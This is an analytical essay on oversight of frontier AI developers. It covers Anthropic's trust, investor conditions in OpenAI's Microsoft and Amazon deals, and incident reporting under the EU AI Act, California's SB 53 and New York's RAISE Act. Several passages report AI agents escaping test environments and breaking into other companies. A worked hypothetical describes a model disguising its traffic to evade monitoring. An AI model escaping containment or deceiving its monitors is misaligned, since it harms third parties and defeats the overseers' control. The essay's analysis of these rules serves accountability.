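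Anthropic says the shareholders' power is a failsafe, needed because the trust is an experiment and few people get an experiment right on the first try. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats, because there would be more experience to draw on and more at stake. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects shareholders against the trustees' actions.

Fried and Reiter make a stronger case for the failsafe. They point out that trustees answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to pursue a vague mission well, so they may do too much or too little. Their main cautionary example from AI is OpenAI in 2023, where most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their own seats and, in their view, the attempt may have left the company less safe. Afterward, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen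 at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The failsafe makes his answer more believable.

Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the failsafe if humanity is really at risk, partly because they would fear public anger or government action. This assumes that investors would recognize the danger. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the first sign they saw of their escaped agents, and shareholders would know much less. The failsafe is also likely to influence trustees before anyone uses it. In an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried predicted that trustees would back off if investors strongly opposed a plan. They might do so whether or not the plan was wise.

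The two researchers look at these arrangements mainly as a risk to investors, but they concede that the failsafe weakens the trustees' ability to carry out their mission. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

### A duty that few people can enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The public can't sue to enforce this duty.

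Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might sue the company for the harm, but could not sue the directors for giving safety too little weight. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can bring that claim. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent.

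The listing therefore made such a suit much easier to start. Two percent of Anthropic would cost about $22 billion at the offer price, while $2 million buys roughly 24,000 shares. Many investment funds can now qualify, though most bought the shares to make money. The trust probably can't, since it holds a single share with no claim on profits.

Directors face a lenient test if a shareholder does sue. Under the Delaware statute, a director meets the duty to balance these interests if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If the board read a risk report, heard objections from its safety staff, and released a model anyway because a rival was about to release a similar one, a court would be very unlikely to overturn the decision, even if the judge would have waited. The same test would protect a board that delayed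 a profitable model for a year, so the law allows directors to favor safety but does not require them to. Anthropic's prospectus accordingly warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities.

Anthropic explained that it wanted a trust because its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to consider the public's interests but did not make them answerable to the public. The trust goes further because its trustees can replace most of the directors.

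Outsiders can't easily hold the trustees to their purpose either. A trust normally has beneficiaries who can go to court, but this is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of particular people. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. It isn't a charity, so attorneys general presumably lack the charity-law power over it that they used at OpenAI.

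### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a veto

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, shows how a parent company can wear down an independent body that has much clearer powers. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission and brand to a separate board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and only they could ask to remove one of their own. They could stop the chief executive, whom Unilever appointed, from using the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

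The arrangement worked quietly for about 20 years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of its Israeli distributor, which also sold ice cream in the West Bank. Several US states sold their Unilever shares in response. Fried and Reiter count billions of dollars in lost market value among the costs, though Unilever also published disappointing results around that time.

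In June 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the distributor rights to keep selling the ice cream under Hebrew and Arabic names without having to renew a license. The directors sued, settled and sued again in 2024. They had a contractual right to protect the brand, but Unilever controlled the assets and acted before a court could decide whether it was allowed to.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified chair Anuradha Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and by late January 2026 only the two directors chosen by the parent company were left. The board kept its veto over the use of the brand, but everyone who had fought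 to use that veto was gone.

Magnum told Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, that the changes were consistent with the original merger agreement and its normal governance. It has also said that a new independent chair will appoint new directors. The former directors call this corporate overreach and have asked to add the changes to their lawsuit, which accuses Unilever of trying to silence the brand's activism. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed major parts of the suit in August 2026.

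Part of the directors' difficulty was that Ben & Jerry's had only one shareholder. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, argues that such a subsidiary is dangerously exposed to a parent company with other motives. A shareholder lawsuit does not help when the only shareholder is the party the directors are complaining about.

Anthropic has many shareholders, and its trustees hold their power through a share, so changing the bylaws alone should not be enough to remove them. The trustees also choose their own successors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. Their security depends mainly on how hard it is to change the certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement, and on whether the founders and employees who can overrule them choose to do so.

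## Conditions that investors attach to money for AI companies

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but their shares normally carry no votes. An investor without votes has to protect itself through its investment contract, for example by withholding part of the money until a specified event occurs. Since 2019, OpenAI has agreed to several such terms, which reflect its investors' concerns.

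### Money that depended on a new legal form

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent capped their returns. They wanted ordinary shares without a cap. OpenAI did not publish the terms, but press reports said the investment would turn into debt if the company failed to restructure within two years, though some said instead that investors could ask for their money back.

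By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also faced an earlier deadline. It stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not convert by December 31, according to the news article *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, so the investors never had to act.

These triggers were well made in one respect, because anyone can check whether a company has changed its legal form by a certain date and neither side has to estimate anything. But they made it expensive for OpenAI to keep the structure that gave its nonprofit full control, so they worked against an existing form of oversight.

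The deadlines also seem to have given bargaining power to parties that had not set them. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft seemed to win several concessions in return. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also object, and with $10 billion at stake, OpenAI had good reason to agree quickly to the commitments they sought. A condition meant to loosen the nonprofit's control may therefore have helped the states preserve some of it.

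### Who could declare artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI included a capability trigger that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The most advanced systems would then stay with the nonprofit.

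A clause like this needs a definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that is hard to test. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a different definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

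That definition replaced a capability threshold with one for earning power. A model that could help an amateur build a weapon would not cross it unless it was also enormously profitable, while a harmless and very popular assistant might. Applying the definition also required a forecast, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and the two companies could have argued for years about whether they could.

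According to TechRadar, only OpenAI could activate this trigger until October 2025. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because Microsoft's rights would end, whereas a developer under a safety framework may be tempted to overlook a crossed threshold.

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced with its restructuring, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Because the panel would act only after a declaration, it would give Microsoft the protection it needed against a false one but would not catch a failure to declare. OpenAI stood to gain from a premature declaration and Microsoft from a missed one, so each had a reason to accept a neutral panel. No party to a company's own safety framework has a comparable financial interest in strict judgments of its thresholds.

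The October agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI or the panel.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
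| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, keeps exclusive access for developers until AGI | Allowed on any cloud |

OpenAI described the new payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone. As recently as February, OpenAI and Microsoft had said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

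OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity and predictability. To illustrate with invented numbers, if OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until AGI, a dispute over whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2029 would be worth $10 billion, and a panel of experts would have to settle it using a contested definition. An end date of 2030 and a cap leave almost nothing to argue about. Anthropic made a similar choice when it tied its trust's board seats to dates and money raised.

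The clause gave nobody a right to inspect a model or delay its release, so it was never a safety measure. But ending it removed OpenAI's only promise to a business partner that outside experts would judge how far its technology had come.

### Amazon's $50 billion

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and a further $35 billion later, which OpenAI said would follow "when certain conditions are met". Press reports described the conditions as a stock market listing or a technological milestone, and The Information suggested that the milestone might be AGI.

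Amazon told its shareholders in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that it could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked. The two events only determined when it had to buy them. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter in which OpenAI and Amazon set out the terms, contains these main provisions.

| Provision | What activates it | Who reports it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase | Amazon's own decision | Amazon | OpenAI must sell, normally on the sixth business day |
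| "Mandatory Funding Event" | A milestone blacked out in the public copy | OpenAI, within two business days | Amazon must buy all remaining shares within five business days of the notice |
| Stock market listing | OpenAI's notice, at least six weeks before the expected listing | OpenAI | Amazon must buy all remaining shares, four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly files to list, whichever is later |
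| "Specified Event" | Also blacked out | OpenAI, within two business days of its senior managers learning of it | Apparently, Amazon can hold off buying until the event ends |
| Expiry | The end of 2028, or the end of a linked commercial agreement | Nobody has to | Any remaining commitment lapses |

Two events could force Amazon to pay, and both protected OpenAI. They gave the developer a claim on $35 billion if things went well, unlike loan terms that give a lender power over a company when things go badly. Amazon's protection came from the conditions for each purchase. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief had to certify that its key statements to investors were still true. OpenAI could not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators had to have given any required approvals. Further conditions about commercial agreements were also blacked out. Amazon could waive any of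 the conditions that protected it.

According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon reported on July 31 that it had paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and the last $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. *Amazon*, an article in the Greek outlet LiFO that draws on the Financial Times, reports that neither condition had been met.

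The payments support that account. Either event would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, unless the law allowed it to buy only some of them. The $13.7 billion covered less than half of the remaining shares, so Amazon almost certainly made that payment by choice. The conditions therefore most likely did not need to be met, changed or waived, because Amazon used its right to buy early.

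Amazon's reasons for paying early are less obvious. The price was fixed in February and works out at about $688 a share, so Amazon could have waited and still bought at that price if OpenAI became more valuable. By paying early, it also gave up the right to pay nothing more if OpenAI missed its milestone and had not listed by the end of 2028. Its reasons were probably commercial, since OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years on Amazon's cloud services and needed cash to train its models.

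Nobody outside the two companies can say for certain what the milestone was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) calls it technological, and LiFO describes it as the presentation of an innovative product. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire inferred that the milestone was something other than AGI. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, like Microsoft's, so his remark doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at AGI.

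Amazon blacked out these terms, which covered the event that could have forced the largest payment in OpenAI's biggest funding round. It used a rule that lets companies withhold details that are private and "not material", meaning too minor for shareholders to need to know. The sum involved was only a little over 1 percent of Amazon's market value.

### What an investor in rival developers may see

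Amazon's early payments gave it about 5 percent of OpenAI. It has also promised up to $33 billion to Anthropic and had paid $18 billion of that by the end of July. Amazon also builds its own Nova models. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI at the time of the restructuring and has invested $5 billion in Anthropic. Both companies sell the cloud services that these developers run on.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces competition law, published a staff study of such arrangements, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity, some rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to consultation, some control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud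 services.

The study also found that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. Such access would be useful to an overseer, but the staff treated it as a competition problem, alongside the risks that other companies would lose access to chips and talent and that developers would find it costly to change provider.

US competition law limits how investors that back rival companies can use such access. Competitors may not exchange sensitive information, such as future prices and launch dates, in ways that reduce competition, including through a shared investor. If Amazon learned that OpenAI would release a coding model in March at half the usual price, and the news reached the Amazon staff who deal with Anthropic, Anthropic could react before any customer had seen the offer. The law also restricts one person from serving as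 a director of two competing companies, and regulators apply this restriction to firms that put different representatives on each board.

Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators in several places were examining the companies' partnership. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made progress. As a result, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, lost a regular source of information about the company.

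Investors can lower the legal risk by taking non-voting shares. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) describes this as the established structure for such deals, because it gives investors a share of the profits without control and has tended to keep the deals out of formal merger review. But it leaves some of the companies that have invested the most with very little formal say.

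Competition law does not rule out a right to safety information. A report that a model escaped from a test environment need not mention prices or launch dates. An independent evaluator could receive the full details and tell each investor only whether a specified event had happened and whether the developer had fixed the cause. Amazon's letter already works a little like this, because OpenAI has to notify Amazon of certain events but does not have to open its records.

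### What a stock market listing adds

Because Amazon is listed and OpenAI is not, the public learned the terms and dates of these payments from the investor's filings.

A US listed company publishes audited accounts once a year and unaudited ones every quarter. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, has standing sections on risk factors, cybersecurity and legal proceedings. Between these reports, a company must file a Form 8-K when certain events occur, generally within four business days. These events include signing a major agreement, buying another company, going bankrupt, and the departure of a chief executive. Amazon filed its report on the OpenAI letter the day the parties signed the letter.

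This tripwire activates an information right for everyone at once, so investors do not have to organize a vote or negotiate access. It also avoids the problem of private fund managers giving one investor better information than another. A false or misleading filing can lead to regulatory action and shareholder lawsuits, which gives the company a reason to report honestly.

Since December 2023 the list has included material cybersecurity incidents. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

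If OpenAI had been listed in 2026, this rule might have done little to speed up its disclosure. OpenAI did not understand what the May traffic meant until July, so the four-day deadline would not have started running before then. OpenAI might also have judged the incident immaterial to a company worth $852 billion, given the limited damage to outsiders. The rule also defines an incident by the danger to the listed company's own systems and the information in them, so it would cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's network much more clearly than the harm to Hugging Face.

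A dangerous capability in an unreleased model is not on the list. Suppose a company with $60 billion in yearly sales finds that a new model gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and postpones the release, losing $300 million in sales. Few investors would notice a loss of 0.5 percent of revenue, so the company would probably have no duty to tell them. If it released the model anyway, these rules would count harm to other people only so far as it affected the share price, mainly through possible lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

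Investors can't tell from the general warnings in a company's risk factors whether it has found a model that could cause serious harm. The company can write every year that its models might cause such harm, and the statement will be true both before and after the discovery.

### Whether any investor trigger follows danger

The publicly disclosed triggers in OpenAI's deals are a stock market listing, a restructuring by a set date, and AGI defined by profit, so they mostly concern commercial success or corporate form. The nearest exception is the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, which extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The October announcement did not explain what those guardrails were or who would check them, and the April announcement did not repeat the phrase.

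Another possible exception is the blacked-out "Specified Event" in Amazon's letter, which could cover a serious security failure. The timing of the final instalment is some evidence against this. LiFO, citing a person familiar with the deal, reports that OpenAI received it the week after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. The incident may not have counted as a Specified Event, or Amazon may have waived the condition.

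Investors may still negotiate danger triggers in private. Amazon's letter became public because Amazon is a listed company, and the letter refers to a separate investment letter and a collaboration agreement that are not in the public filings. Side letters with private funds are normally confidential, so a safety clause in one could easily go unnoticed.

There are still good reasons to expect such clauses to be rare. An investor loses its money if a developer fails commercially, but other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. An ability that alarms safety researchers can also be very valuable, such as finding software flaws faster than any person. An investor that insists on awkward terms may lose its place, as with popular private funds. This last reason applies less to Amazon, which had bargaining power because it supplied about 41 percent of a $122 billion round. The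 public terms suggest it used much of that power to win cloud business.

A danger trigger would not be hard to draft, because Amazon's letter already contains most of the necessary terms. The parties could have listed an AI agent's escape from a test environment as a Specified Event. As long as any of the $21.3 billion was unpaid, OpenAI would then have had to tell Amazon about an escape within two business days of its senior managers learning of it. Before Amazon paid the rest, an outside expert could have confirmed that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

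Even so, the two-day limit would have started only when senior managers knew about the traffic, and in May only some engineers had seen it. Amazon could also have waived the condition to protect its cloud contract. The letter gives no one outside the deal a right to enforce its terms, so the people a dangerous model might harm could not have objected.

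## Reporting duties and enforcement powers under AI laws

A legislature can bind a developer that never agreed to oversight and give rights to officials who have not invested in the company. Three laws do this for the most advanced AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it is closer to California's law than the earlier version was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

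| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training compute and serious incidents | Training compute, yearly revenue and critical safety incidents | As in California |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations; for incidents, a death, serious harm or a serious security breach | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties; for incidents, mostly injury or catastrophe | As in California |
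| Who measures and reports | The developer, though a scientific panel can raise an alert | The developer, though anyone may report an incident | As in California |
| Right activated | To demand information, test the model, require fixes and remove the model from the market | To receive a report and pass it to other agencies | As in California, and the state can add reporting rules |
| Who may use it | The Commission, through its AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
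| How it ends | The company refutes the presumption of risk or makes binding commitments | No set procedure | No set procedure |

In the EU, the Commission gains most of its powers over a model when the model crosses the compute threshold, so it can ask questions without waiting for an incident. In the two states, officials receive a report after an incident but gain few other powers.

### The EU's threshold, alerts and deadlines

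The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or of learning that it will. A developer training on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would exceed it on the 29th day. Because the developer could calculate this in advance, the notice may be due before training starts.

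The company can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. A designation can follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel may issue an alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, and it must give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to.

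Companies with such models must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets the actual deadlines:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
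- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk controls work, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

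### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission's least intrusive power is a formal request for information, which sets a deadline and carries possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, appoint outside experts to help and ask for access to the source code. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A company can avoid this by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding, much as a borrower can cure a breach of a loan contract.

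Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. On August 29, 2026, it sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It separately asked unnamed companies, including some of the most advanced developers, about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over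 their agents' intrusions into other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission does not appear to have formally evaluated, restricted or recalled a model yet.

According to Constantin's article, lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. One difficulty is its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines, however, treat everything a company does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's life. On that reading, the Act would cover an escape by a test version of a model that the company later sells, but perhaps not an escape by a model it uses only for research. The power to recall a model is also of little use if nobody outside the company has the model.

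It is also unclear which incidents companies must report. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their first incidents before the public knew (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). OpenAI later filed an incident report after its agents used a German developers' site as a message board (*Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, ABC Color, 2026), but it filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software code (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv). According to the Euractiv article, the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but might not have to report later incidents.

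Employees and contractors can also write to the AI Office through an anonymous inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. This gives the Office information that doesn't depend on the company's view of what is serious.

### Who must report in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, share most of their definitions. Both apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

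Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report on risks from internal use, and only they face penalties for failing to report. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $5 billion from investors could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and face no fine under either law for hiding an incident.

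Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

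A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

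CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting threshold as a high bar that only deaths, injuries or a catastrophe can meet. Under the deception clause, however, a company may have to report a deceptive model before anyone is hurt. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model, neither state would be entitled to a report until the theft led to injury or catastrophe. A company that has signed the EU code would have to report the theft within five days.

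### Deadlines, internal use and whistleblowers

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. In both states, companies must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

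Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself, while a New York developer needs the office's agreement. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks mostly don't cover internal use before release, a gap these summaries address. However, the summaries are confidential. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to the bill removed these risk assessments from public disclosure, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

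SB 53 bars a developer from punishing "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

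California's AI whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices strange traffic may not qualify, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law already protects workers, including some contractors, who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

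### What a state can do after a report

The California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Both states can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. The developer can still loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

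Under these laws, neither state can do much beyond seeking penalties. The office that receives an incident report must review it and may pass it to other parts of government. It can't demand the logs, send in an inspector, interview staff or stop a test. An attorney general who wants to do more has to use other laws, as California did when it subpoenaed and sued OpenAI.

New York's office may have more scope to expand its role, because it can adopt rules for requesting further information after an incident. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The office has no power to refuse a statement on safety grounds, as a licensing body might, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid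 fees.

### An incident noticed on day 1 and understood on day 60

Suppose RAISE is already in force, and a company that has signed the EU code is testing a new version of a model it already sells. On day 1 an engineer notices the test environment sending data to an unfamiliar address. On day 60 an audit finds that the model broke into another firm, copied its confidential files, and disguised the traffic to get past the company's monitoring. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million.

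| | Does it count? | When the clock starts | Report due | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Day 60, when the company learns that its model was involved | Day 65 | The dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence and response, with later updates |
| California | Only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Day 60, if "discovering" means understanding | Day 75 | The date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
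| New York | On the same condition as in California | Day 60, or earlier if the company already knew enough | Day 63 | The same four items as in California |

Neither state would be entitled to a report if the model had not disguised its traffic. The company initially decides whether the deception was serious enough to qualify, and it has reason to conclude that it wasn't.

SB 53 doesn't define "discover". If the word meant noticing the traffic, the report would be due on day 16, before the company could explain why the event qualified. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define the term themselves. This gives a cautious company a clear procedure, but a less careful company could use its definition to delay reporting.

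New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay its report by not reaching a conclusion. Suppose that on day 40 a second engineer finds log entries showing the break-in and the disguise. The company then arguably has enough facts to form a reasonable belief, so its report would be due on day 43 even if managers did not discuss the matter until day 60. A court might still have to decide whether one engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

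The quarterly summaries would not necessarily help. If one were due on day 45, the company could honestly leave the incident out.

None of the three laws gives the authorities anything on day 1. In November 2026, advisers to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended cutting the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would bring the report forward from day 75 to day 62, but it would not shorten the 60 days before the company understood what had happened. The advisers also want to widen the range of reportable incidents, which would matter more here than the shorter deadline because California might otherwise receive no report. A duty to report unexplained connections from sealed test environments would start the reporting period on day 1.

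### Compute as a legal threshold

Legislators chose compute largely because it is easy to calculate in advance and to check, although it is a crude measure of danger. SB 53 also aims to avoid burdening smaller companies.

A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A developer could then build that model without coming under either state's law, though the model would still be just above the EU's threshold.

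Growth in training compute creates the opposite problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the EU and state thresholds, in only about a year and a half, and models that few people would call frontier models will eventually cross both thresholds.

The EU can correct both errors, since a company can contest the presumption and the panel can flag a dangerous model below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but changing the threshold would still require a new law. New York's revised act has no such scheduled review, though its office must include any recommended updates in its annual reports.

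Compute seems a reasonable way to decide which companies must answer questions, but it would be a poor basis for halting a model. None of the three laws uses it for that.

### Burden, confidentiality and agencies' capacity

The tech industry association Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 because it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection is weaker now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. The cost also looks modest for the companies with the fullest duties, since three compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold less than 0.2 percent of its revenue.

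OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI is under investigation and has reasons to look cooperative, but the request is specific and fits what went wrong.

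A better complaint is that the reporting duties overlap. In the invented incident, the company might have to file three reports by three dates, under at least two definitions of an incident. Both states let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own once the state office has approved it, but neither accepts reports filed in the EU as a substitute.

California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The exemptions may make companies more candid, and publishing details of a weakness could help attackers. But Anthropic might never have searched its own test records if OpenAI had reported its incident only in confidence. Both laws let officials share reports within government but provide no procedure for warning other developers. California will publish anonymized totals from January 2027 and New York from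 January 2028, which is too slow for a warning. An office could solve much of this by sending developers a short anonymous description of each new type of incident within days.

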